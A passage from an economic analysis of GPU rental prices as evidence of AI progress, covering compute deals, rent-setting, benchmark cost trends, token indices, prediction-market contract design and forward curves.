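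Google was paying partly for speed. It described the capacity as a bridge while demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, was surging, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*. Sean Cray, an analyst at Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX can charge a premium to customers who need computing immediately. The contract runs until mid-2029 but has a 90-day cancellation clause, so it is a much smaller commitment than its end date suggests. A buyer would pay extra to get 110,000 GPUs at once, with the right to cancel, even if its models had not improved.

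Still, the deals support part of the capability argument. SpaceX's model, Grok, has lagged behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and SpaceX chose to rent out much of its computing capacity to companies that could earn more from it. If chips go to whoever has the most profitable models, rents should eventually reflect what those models earn.

But SpaceX also has a customer that is still trying to catch up. Reflection, an Nvidia-backed start-up that develops open models, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029 for GB300s and other hardware, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). At Google's rate, that would rent about 18,000 GPUs. Reflection is probably paying mostly with investors' money, so its payments reflect what investors hope its models will become.

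### Which buyer sets the rent?

Later in 2026, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh by how much revenue from the best models exceeds their computing costs. He measures both in dollars per megawatt of computing per year. The last column below converts his figures at 480 GB300s per megawatt, the ratio SemiAnalysis uses for large deals.

| | Per megawatt per year | Per GPU-hour |
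|---|---|---|
| Typical cost of computing | $10–15 million | $2.38–3.57 |
| What SpaceX charges Anthropic and Google | $25 million and $40 million | $5.95 and $9.51 |
| Anthropic's revenue at its highest | $50 million | $11.89 |

Anthropic has earned three to five times what the computing it uses to serve customers usually costs. The gap can persist because the rental price depends on what the last buyer who still gets a machine will pay, and that buyer usually has less to gain than the buyer who can make the best use of it.

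Suppose a market has 100 GPUs. A leading laboratory can use 40 of them and earn $12 an hour from each. Other companies want 80 and can earn $4 an hour from each. The laboratory takes its 40, the others compete for the remaining 60, and the rent settles at about $4. Now the laboratory releases a much better model and earns $24 an hour from each GPU. If it still needs only 40, the rent stays at about $4.

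The rent rises only if the better model also makes the laboratory want so many GPUs that it has to outbid everyone else for them. Even then, a single laboratory would need to pay only slightly more than $4. The rent would move towards $24 only if a second laboratory with an equally good model bid against it.

According to Patel, OpenAI and Anthropic are taking about 30% of the computing capacity added in 2026, and he expects their combined share to rise to 40–50% in 2027. To take 70% or more in 2028, in his account, they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, or about $6 to $12 per GPU-hour.

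Yet Patel also predicts that most computing will still sell for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027, when the laboratories might be earning $70 million to $80 million per megawatt. Most cloud companies have to borrow to build, and lenders want a customer to sign first, so the cloud company and the customer agree the rent before the chips are running. SpaceX could charge more because it had already built its data centres. If both of Patel's predictions are right, typical rents will be around a quarter of what laboratories earn from the best models, and changes in rents will be a poor guide to how good those models are.

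Open models affect rents in two opposite ways. They limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for tokens, which reduces what those companies earn per GPU. But they also give everyone else a model they can run at a profit. According to Patel, anyone can rent a rack of GB300s at the usual price, download the weights of the Chinese open model Kimi, and earn more than the rent. In the example, an open model that raised the other companies' earnings from $4 to $5 would raise the rent by 25%, even if the leading laboratory's model hadn't changed. In such a market, the rent would track the capability of the best free model more closely than that of the best model overall.

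Over a longer period, supply matters more than either. When rents are well above the cost of a new machine, companies add more machines, and enough new capacity would bring rents back towards that cost, however valuable the work. One of Dwarkesh's readers compared this to Bitcoin mining, where miners kept adding machines until each one barely covered its costs. Chip factories take years to build, so rents can stay high for a long time before they fall.

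### Better algorithms can push rents down

GPU rents can fall while AI improves, and the improvement can itself be a cause. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which was about as good as Meta's Llama 3 405B but took around a tenth of the computing to train. After R1, a model built on V3, became popular in early 2025, many commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer GPUs.

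Epoch AI argued the opposite in an essay at the time, for two reasons. If each unit of computing produces a better model, a large training run becomes a better investment. And if AI services become cheaper, customers buy more of them, especially where AI can replace other inputs such as labour. Epoch AI also warned against assuming that this always happens, since efficiency gains in energy markets usually reduce total use.

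A small extension of the demand curve shows what this means for rents. Let a be the amount of AI work that one GPU-hour produces and R the rent, so that a unit of work costs R ÷ a. If the number of GPUs is fixed and demand for AI work has elasticity e, then

R₂/R₁ = (a₂/a₁)^(1 − 1/e)

Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, has fallen by a factor of about three a year. Suppose an advance of that size applies to all AI work:

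| Elasticity of demand for AI work | GPU-hours wanted at the old rent | Rent if the number of GPUs is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −42% | −67% |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 2 | +200% | +73% |

The same advance could cut rental prices by two thirds or raise them by almost three quarters, so a forecaster who saw only prices could not tell whether progress had been fast or slow.

The elasticity can also change as a technology matures. Computers became vastly cheaper throughout the second half of the twentieth century, and American spending on them grew as a share of the economy until 2000, when it reached about 1% of GDP. The share then fell, although computers kept improving. Epoch AI put it at about 0.6% in early 2025, compared with 60% for wages. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid a similar decline if it can do a large part of human work, but not if it stalls at the level of a good chatbot.

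### Do rents jump when new models come out?

On Ornn's index, the B200's rental price rose 114% in about six weeks, from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95. One explanation offered at the time was that new models cause such jumps, since every major release since September 2025 had come before or during one. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 were said to need newer chips because they handle longer inputs, which take more memory.

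Economists would test this with an event study. They would list the releases before looking at prices, choose a window around each one, and compare the price change in those windows with the change at other times. "Before or during" sets no window at all, and the length of the window makes a huge difference. Suppose there were eight major releases in 240 days, evenly spaced, and five price jumps that had nothing to do with them:

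| A jump counts if it comes within | Share of days that count | Chance that all five jumps count |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days of a release | 23% | 0.07% |
| 14 days | 47% | 2% |
| 21 days | 70% | 17% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% |

Five matches out of five would be strong evidence with a one-week window, but with a one-month window they would be guaranteed even if releases had no effect. A steady price rise causes a similar problem, because any release during those six weeks would have coincided with it.

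The test should also include model releases that didn't coincide with a jump in rental prices. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, but that month the B200's rental price fell to within 28 cents of the H200's as new supply arrived. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, near the end of the six-week rise, so it can't have caused most of the rise unless companies were renting B200s in advance.

It is also unclear why a release would move the rental market immediately. According to Patel, OpenAI gets the vast majority of its computing through five-year contracts, so it would not usually rent B200s by the hour for a new model. If OpenAI ran short of computing, its customers might turn to other clouds, but that would take longer and be harder to link to the release date.

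Changes in the H200's rent would be a useful control because they would reflect anything that affected all Nvidia chips. The gap between the two chips' rents widened to $1.80 by April, so something affected the B200 in particular. New AI models could have widened the gap, but delays in delivering Blackwell machines would have had the same effect.

The memory shortage and the contract renewals described earlier were also happening in the same weeks, and OpenAI had just raised $110 billion and Anthropic $30 billion. According to the interview with Patel, renting a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year. At that price, OpenAI's $110 billion would rent all the computing capacity it then had for more than three years.

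The measured price increase also depends on the index. Silicon Data's B200 index rose 24% in March, much less than Ornn's rose over the six weeks. New models may well have raised demand for B200s, but a handful of releases and one volatile index can't show how much.

### Progress that bypasses the rental market

Much of the computing behind AI progress isn't bought at current market prices. Some of it runs on chips that the companies using them own, and much of the rest runs on chips rented under long contracts. A laboratory that signed a contract in 2024 pays the 2024 rate, whatever models it now runs on those chips.

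Laboratories also use most of their computing for work that brings in no revenue directly. Patel estimates that research takes about 50%, training the final models 10%, and serving customers 40%. He thinks the share for customers is now falling, even though each megawatt could earn more, because laboratories expect a higher return from research. Laboratories have also held back some of their strongest models, and a model used only inside the company earns nothing from customers.

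AI use within OpenAI has grown very fast. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. In mid-August the figure was about $600. That growth is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median researcher's use, measured in output tokens, rose more than 50-fold between November 2025 and June 2026.

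If OpenAI's list prices bring in as much per megawatt as Anthropic's best figure, or $11.89 per GPU-hour, then $2,400 a day corresponds to roughly 200 GPU-hours, or about eight GPUs running all day for one researcher. OpenAI doesn't pay itself for these GPUs, so no index of completed rentals includes them. They affect rental prices only indirectly, by leaving less capacity for customers or forcing OpenAI to rent more.

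OpenAI also measured capability directly. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Rents did not consistently track that improvement. Ornn's B200 price almost quadrupled between early March and late November. The H100's price hardly changed, as far as the two available measures can be compared, from $2.80 on SemiAnalysis's composite in March to $2.74 on the transaction index in October.

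### The cost of reaching the same score

The price customers pay for a fixed level of performance tracks AI progress better than GPU rental prices do. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures this price using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions; AIME, a set of competition maths problems; and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix.

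The researchers collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages and used the cheapest provider of each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model needed for the whole benchmark. Then they fitted this equation:

ln(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) + β₂ × t + error

Here s is the model's score, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and t is time in years. Because the equation controls for the score, β₂ measures how fast the price changes for models that score equally well. For example, a β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of 5.3 each year (e^1.67 ≈ 5.3).

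The main results leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price:

| Benchmark | Price falls each year by a factor of | 90% confidence interval | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

The first two results are solid evidence of a large price fall, though its exact speed is uncertain. The third is too imprecise to show whether the price fell, since its range includes factors below 1, which would mean a price rise. When the researchers include every model, the factors are smaller, at 3.8 for GPQA-Diamond and 7.0 for AIME.

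Customers' costs for the same GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, or about 14 over the 19 months of the study. One-year H100 rents fell by a factor of only about 1.6 between early 2024 and October 2025. Even if every provider had passed on that fall in full, other causes would have to account for the remaining factor of almost nine.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate those reasons. Anyone can run an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the hardware. For open models alone, the price fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7 on AIME. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute a factor of about three a year to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. Their hardware adjustment assumes the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year. That was reasonable for the period they studied, but applying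 it to early 2026, when rents were rising, would understate algorithmic progress.

Prices fell much faster for the best models than for weak ones. They fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and by a factor of 1.7 a year in the lowest. This difference helps to explain why published estimates vary so widely. Epoch AI found that prices fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, while OpenAI considers a 40-fold fall per year a reasonable estimate.

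Another reason is that many estimates use the price per token. A newer model might cost a tenth as much per token but use five times as many tokens to reason, so each answer costs half as much rather than a tenth. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this error by measuring the cost of running the whole benchmark.

The same study found that the cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore came from spending more. Among the models in the main results, holding the price constant cut the yearly improvement by about half on GPQA-Diamond but by only about 15% on AIME.

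A falling price for the same benchmark score is good evidence that AI is becoming cheaper, but it doesn't show how far the best models have advanced. It can also exaggerate progress if developers train models to do well on that benchmark, or if providers accept lower profits. Even so, this measure holds performance constant, which no GPU index does.

### Token price indices

Ornn now publishes prices for tokens as well as for GPUs. *The First Frontier AI Token Price Index*, an announcement by an adviser to Ornn who has a financial interest in the company, describes separate daily indices for Anthropic and OpenAI. Each index is the total dollars customers paid divided by the total tokens they bought. Actual payments are a better measure than list prices because discounts for repeated inputs can make the average cost much lower.

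But this kind of average changes with the mix of models customers use, which the announcement presents as a strength. Suppose a laboratory charges $10 per million tokens for its best model and $1 for a small one, and 20% of the tokens come from the best model. The index is $2.80. If customers move to an even split, perhaps because the best model has improved, the index almost doubles to $5.50, even though neither price has changed. If the laboratory instead improved the small model so much that customers left the expensive one, the index would fall towards $1. Better AI can therefore move the index up or down.

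The average price per token also depends on the mix of tokens. AI agents reread the same files and instructions many times, and providers charge less for repeated input than for new output. A shift from short chats to long agent sessions could therefore lower the average price per token even as each customer's bill rises.

This makes a recent fall in another index hard to interpret. The LLM Token Expenditure Index dropped from more than $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents on 5 September, according to ITPro. H100 rents rose 22% on Ornn's index in the month to 7 September. Providers may have been getting more tokens out of each GPU-hour or accepting lower profits, or their customers may have switched to cheaper models and sent more repeated input. An index that tracked each model's price separately, for a fixed mix of new input, repeated input and output, would rule out the change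 in customers' usage as an explanation.

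## How should a forecaster use GPU prices?

GPU prices are most useful for questions about what computing costs. A company can use them to plan a budget without knowing whether supply or demand moved the price. To estimate total demand or the pace of AI progress, a forecaster needs other data as well.

### Budgets, delays and old chips

A company forecasting its budget should use the price of the product it will rent. A start-up that needs a few GPUs next week should look at on-demand rates from sellers with machines available, and one about to sign for a year should look at one-year contract prices. Hourly rents hardly matter to a large laboratory in the middle of a long contract. Augment, an investment site, describes contracted capacity as stable and the hourly market as volatile.

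Rental prices also put a value on delay. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares ways of powering American data centres, and counts the income lost while GPUs wait for electricity:

Lost value = number of GPUs × idle hours × rental price

The study uses $2.40 per H100-hour. At that price, leaving 10,000 H100s idle for four months costs their owner about $70 million in lost rent. At $3.53, the advertised median in October 2026, the loss would be $103 million. Both figures assume the owner could have rented out every GPU for every hour without lowering the market price. But when a company compares two power sources, the rental price matters only for the extra months the slower one takes, because the GPUs would sit idle until the faster one is ready in either case.

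Prices can also show where machines are scarce if the seller sets them locally. AWS's interruptible H100 prices varied widely within a single region, probably because spare capacity varied too. Its 15% increase in January 2026 was uniform, so it didn't show where machines were scarce.

GPU prices can also help a forecaster estimate chip depreciation. A chip's own rent, set against its running costs, is a better guide to its remaining value than the gap between its rent and a newer chip's. In April 2026, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) read the widening gap between B200 and H200 rents as a sign that older chips were losing value. But between then and late November, the H200's rent on Ornn's index rose from about $3.15 to $6.53 an hour, even as the gap grew from $1.80 to $2.54.

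### One training run at four prices

People often estimate the cost of training a model by multiplying GPU-hours by a rental rate. Chung and Du (2026) did this in *PocketRL* for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. They compared their own code with five other code bases on 100 training steps of a 27-billion-parameter model.

The cheapest rival, LoGRA, took 3.9 hours on eight H100s, or 31.2 GPU-hours. PocketRL did the work for $23.59 on four RTX 5090 gaming cards. The table keeps that cost fixed and changes only the H100 rate:

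| H100 rate | Where the rate comes from | Cost with LoGRA | Saving with PocketRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.35 | One-year contracts, March 2026 | $73 | 68% |
| $2.74 | Completed rentals, October 2026 | $85 | 72% |
| $3.30 | Implied by Chung and Du's costs | $103 | 77% |
| $6.88 | AWS on-demand, mid-2026 | $215 | 89% |

PocketRL is cheaper at every rate, but LoGRA's cost almost triples between the first row and the last.

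Comparing GPU-hours on the same chip avoids this problem. On four H100s, PocketRL needs 17.2 GPU-hours, 45% fewer than LoGRA. The dollar saving on H100s is 53%, because Chung and Du's figures imply about $2.80 per GPU-hour for up to four H100s and $3.30 for eight. A forecaster tracking training costs over several years should also hold the rental rate fixed, or a fall in rental prices will look like an improvement in algorithms.

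### How far should a price rise change a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster is choosing between two explanations of the GPU market. One is that demand is growing fast because AI is becoming more capable, and the other is a supply squeeze alone. The forecaster gives the first a 30% chance. Rents then rise 40%, which had a probability of 0.5 under the first explanation and 0.3 under the second. Bayes' rule gives the new chance of the first:

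(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.15 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 42%

A 40% price rise moves the forecast by only 12 percentage points, because a supply squeeze would often cause a similar rise. The forecaster would need six independent pieces of evidence this strong to reach 90%.

The result also depends on which explanations the forecaster considers. Suppose the forecaster initially assigns 30% to capability, 50% to a supply squeeze and 20% to a surge of investment in AI laboratories. If the surge would also produce the price rise with a probability of 0.5, the probability of the capability explanation rises only to 37.5%.

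Now a second index also shows a 40% rise. If it uses the same listings as the first, it was almost certain to do so under either explanation, and the forecaster has learned almost nothing. The table returns to the two-explanation example and starts from 42%:

| Next piece of evidence | Probability if capability drives demand | Probability if supply squeeze | New belief in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
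| Second index, same listings | 0.95 | 0.95 | 42% |
| Second index, wrongly treated as independent | 0.5 | 0.3 | 54% |
| Businesses' spending on AI services jumps | 0.8 | 0.4 | 59% |

Overlap between price datasets can be hard to spot. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (2026) examined 756,152 rows of Vast.ai price history and found that the main file extended an older copy of the same feed, so the two were not independent. The study's reference price for a chip on a given day is the median of three to six quotes. The study also found no source for the true prices of unrecorded offers, so two indices that miss the same offers can agree and both be wrong.

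Even an index with completely separate data would mainly help to confirm that the price rose. It would not show why.

### What to read beside the price

Other series can separate explanations that predict the same price:

| Series | Explanation it helps to rule out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | Sellers raised prices while machines stood empty | Customers may keep GPUs they don't use |
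| Availability | A flat price means a calm market | A test with one GPU says little about large orders |
| Contract length | The rise was a brief spike in small rentals | Lenders may insist on longer contracts |
| Chip shipments | Fewer new chips caused the rise | Delivered chips may be waiting for power |
| Laboratory revenue | Investors' money alone is paying for GPUs | Revenue can grow because of higher prices |
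| Tokens served | Customers are hoarding idle GPUs | Better software serves more tokens per GPU |

A forecaster should track both contract and hourly prices because either can move first. Tunguz wrote in April 2026 that the hourly market leads contract prices by about 90 days. But the reverse had just happened for H100s, when one-year contract prices rose while SemiAnalysis's composite stayed flat.

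Shipments and token counts both need some interpretation. According to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached a record $75.2 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year. That makes a general fall in chip supply less likely, though revenue also rises when chips get more expensive. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* reports that use of open models has grown 350-fold since January 2025. If each token now needed a tenth of the computing, the GPU-hours used to process those tokens would have grown 35-fold. Some of that growth may also have come from customers switching from closed models.

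Forecasters of AI progress already use indicators of this kind. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, used to rely mainly on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added AI labs' revenue and "coding uplift", the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers. The project estimates how quickly the uplift minus one doubles. For example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the uplift minus one is 0.5. If that doubles every six months, they will work three times as fast after a year.

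None of the six forecasting methods listed in the November summary of *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses GPU rental prices. The update forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. This forecast is based mainly on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The project's model includes the amount of computing, but not its price.

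Leaving GPU rental prices out of a forecast seems right. A forecaster who can observe how much AI speeds up research would learn little more from rental prices, which also depend on memory shortages and when data centres open.

### How to write a question about a GPU price

Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets, offer contracts on GPU rents. A contract pays $1 if the answer is yes, so a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. The contracts' rules are a useful guide to what a forecasting question has to specify.

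A forecaster should first check which index a question uses. In April 2026, Robinhood's *Price of NVIDIA H100 SXM compute by Apr 30, 2026* listed thresholds between $1.67 and $1.95 on Ornn's index. Orrery's *The market moved* reports that a Polymarket question on whether Silicon Data's H100 index would hit $2.50 stood at 100 cents that same month, though the page showed no trading volume. A question about "the H100 price" reaching $2.25 could have had opposite answers on the two indices.

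The question should also name the version of the index. SemiAnalysis reserves the right to refine the inputs and parameters of its composites, so the same name could later refer to a different calculation. CF Benchmarks puts a version number and issue date on its method. ComputeNav, a small index publisher, promises in its *Index Methodology* to run the old and new series side by side for at least two periods after a change.

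The chip variant and the unit matter too. Kalshi specifies the H100 SXM but leaves the type of rental to Ornn, which doesn't say publicly how it combines different types. Some sellers use units other than GPU-hours. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a unit from the Chinese company DataCanvas equal to an hour of computing at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes one H100-hour about 3.2 units.

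A question can ask about one day, any day in a period or an average, and the answers can differ. By late May 2026, Ornn's H100 index had jumped to about $3.20 and fallen back to $2.63. Suppose it had spent five days in May at the higher price and the other 26 at the lower one:

| Question | Value that counts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will it hit $3 at any time in May? | $3.20 | Yes |
| Will it be above $3 on 31 May? | $2.63 | No |
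| Will its May average be above $3? | $2.72 | No |

Polymarket and Kalshi have each used more than one of these forms. Struct, which tracks Polymarket, lists one H200 contract that pays out if the index touches a given price on any day, and another that depends on 30 June alone. Kalshi has contracts on monthly averages, but it also has an H200 contract, listed in Solflare's *Price of NVIDIA H200 compute by Jun 30, 2026?* (2026), on whether the value will be above $3.19 "by" 30 June, which could mean on that day or at any time before it. A monthly average is usually the best choice for a forecaster interested in the GPU market, since one odd day hardly affects it.

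A contract's rounding rule can also decide its result. Octagon AI's *NVIDIA H100 SXM Compute Price Up or Down by Apr 10, 2026?* (2026) describes a contract that paid out if the price was above $1.7717 at 5 p.m. Eastern time, with values rounded to two decimal places. If the rules are read literally, a rise to $1.774 would have counted as a fall, because it rounds to $1.77.

Kalshi ignores revisions that Ornn makes after a contract expires. If Ornn has no data by then, every price threshold resolves to No. If a forecaster is 95% sure that the index will be above a threshold, but sees a 4% chance that Ornn will have stopped publishing, the contract is worth about 91 cents.

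Polymarket treats missing data differently, according to Struct's copy of its rules. A daily value becomes final once Ornn publishes the next day's value. If Ornn hasn't done so within seven days, Polymarket uses the latest data available. Two contracts on the same index and date could therefore pay out differently if Ornn's data were missing.

No GPU contract seems to have been publicly disputed so far, but Kalshi and Polymarket have disagreed over other events. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Cardi B had danced in the Super Bowl halftime show without clearly singing. Kalshi found it too unclear whether this was a "performance" and settled at the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes. Polymarket initially resolved its contract to Yes, which traders then disputed. A GPU contract could lead to a similar dispute, because "the price of an H100" is at least as vague as "performance".

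Platforms also make mistakes. According to Event Horizon's *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?*, Kalshi wrongly settled some contracts on American football results and later paid the winners in full.

Polymarket US has registered a contract on whether Ornn's H100 SXM index will be at least $2.50 on 15 March 2027, as reported by Breen, in *Polymarket US Files AI Compute Contracts as CFTC Seeks Standards*. A forecaster could turn it into a more robust question like this:

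- Will the mean of Ornn's daily H100 SXM index, in US dollars per GPU-hour, be at least $2.50 for 1 to 31 March 2027?
- Use the first final value that Ornn publishes for each day, don't round before averaging, and ignore later revisions.
- If Ornn changes its method, use the old series for as long as Ornn publishes it.
- If fewer than 20 daily values exist under the old method, cancel the question.

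For someone who wants to learn about GPU rental prices, cancelling a question when its index is missing is better than resolving it to No, because a missing index is not evidence of a low price.

### What a forward curve shows

A forward curve shows prices for future dates. Silicon Data and Kalshi both publish one for GPU rents, but they build them differently.

Silicon Data works from the prices of contracts of different lengths. In the example near the start, a one-year commitment cost $2.94 an hour and a three-year one $2.10. Ignoring interest, the implied rate for the second and third years is:

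(3 × $2.10 − 1 × $2.94) ÷ 2 = $1.68

Such a rate comes from prices that customers pay, so it is "not simply someone's forecast", as CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, a post on an investment association's forum, stresses. But the calculation attributes the whole discount to expected changes in rents. If customers would want 10% off just for committing to three years instead of one, the three-year rate without that discount would be $2.33 and the implied later rate about $2.03, or 21% higher than the calculation gives.

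Kalshi uses its prediction contracts to estimate future GPU prices, according to The Next Web's *Kalshi builds a forward curve for computing power*. If the "above $4" contract costs 60 cents and the "above $5" contract costs 30 cents, traders put the chance of a price between $4 and $5 at about 30%. With contracts at enough thresholds, a forecaster can estimate how likely each price range is for each date.

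However, these markets can be too thinly traded for their prices to be consistent. For 30 April 2026, Robinhood displayed 92 cents for a contract on an H100 price above $1.95 but only 63 cents for one above $1.91, although any price above $1.95 is also above $1.91. Anyone who could have bought Yes on the lower threshold for 63 cents and No on the higher one for 8 cents would have been guaranteed at least $1 for 71 cents, so at least one of the displayed prices was probably out of date.

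Today's gold price largely fixes the forward price. If gold costs $100 and a year's interest and storage cost $6, a one-year forward should be close to $106. If the forward price were $110, a trader could sell the forward, borrow money to buy gold, store it and deliver it a year later for a safe profit. This doesn't work for computing, because nobody can store an unused GPU-hour. In *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, 杨 cites research that reaches the same conclusion. A GPU-hour with a current price of $2.74 could therefore have a forward price of $2 or $4.

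Where sellers allow subletting, a trader could still rent GPUs for three years and sublet them for the first year, which links the prices of long and short contracts. But the link is loose because finding a tenant takes time and money.

Electricity is also hard to store, and its futures prices differ from plain forecasts. *An Ambit Field Framework for the Full Panel of Day-ahead Electricity Prices* (2025) calculates them with probabilities adjusted for risk. In simple terms:

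Forward price = expected future price + risk premium

An AI company that expects to pay $3.00 an hour next year might accept a forward price of $3.20 to avoid a shortage. A neocloud that expects the same $3.00 but has loans to repay might accept $2.80 to guarantee its income. The premium, which is the forward price minus the expected price, can therefore be positive or negative, and GPU forwards trade too little for anyone to estimate it.

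Researchers began to adapt these ideas to computing in 2026. *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing*, from July, cites earlier work on electricity forwards. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) adds the risk that the seller fails, and applies its method to an H100 forward during the move to the B200. Suppose a GPU-hour will be worth $2.50, but the seller has a 10% chance of failing before delivery, in which case customers would recover 50 cents. A buyer who pays in advance should offer at most 0.9 × $2.50 + 0.1 × $0.50 = $2.30, before interest. A low prepaid price may reflect the risk that the seller fails rather than an expected fall in rents.

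*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) tests futures on token prices in a simulation, using this equation for the logarithm of the price, X:

dX = κ(θ − X)dt + σdW + J dN

The first term pulls the price towards a long-run level θ at speed κ, the second adds everyday noise, and the third adds occasional jumps. The long-run level falls over time, on the assumption that technology makes tokens cheaper. That assumption is reasonable for tokens, but a forecast that applied it to one-year H100 contracts would have missed their 38% rise between October 2025 and March 2026.

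### How accurate have the forecasts been?

There is no long public record of forward prices compared with later rents, and the few forecasts that can be checked give mixed results.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that Kalshi's curves suggested fairly constant computing costs. Ornn's B200 price then rose 48% between late August and late November. Tunguz's April forecast was more accurate. He predicted that the B200 would probably settle above $5 for the summer, and Ornn's price was about $6.10 in late August.

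A third forecast, FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026), is still open. It is about Ornn's average H200 price for that month. In mid-June, when the chip cost between $3.47 and $3.78, FutureSearch thought newer chips were the main force pushing rents down, but allowed for spikes in demand. By late November, the price was $6.53. SpaceX was offering H200s for early 2027 at about $5, which would still be at least 32% above the June level.

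Prediction-market prices are also weak evidence when few people trade. Polymarket's contract on whether the H200 would reach $7 on 30 June attracted 39 traders and about $2,000. The chance implied by Kalshi's H100 contract for 10 April jumped from 3% to 45% in one day on low volume, and Octagon AI found no explanation.

To test forward prices properly, a forecaster would save each one on the day it is published and later compare it with the index value for the delivery month. The forecaster should also compare the errors with those from assuming the index won't change. If the forward curve isn't more accurate than that assumption over several years, it isn't adding useful information, even if many traders contributed to it.
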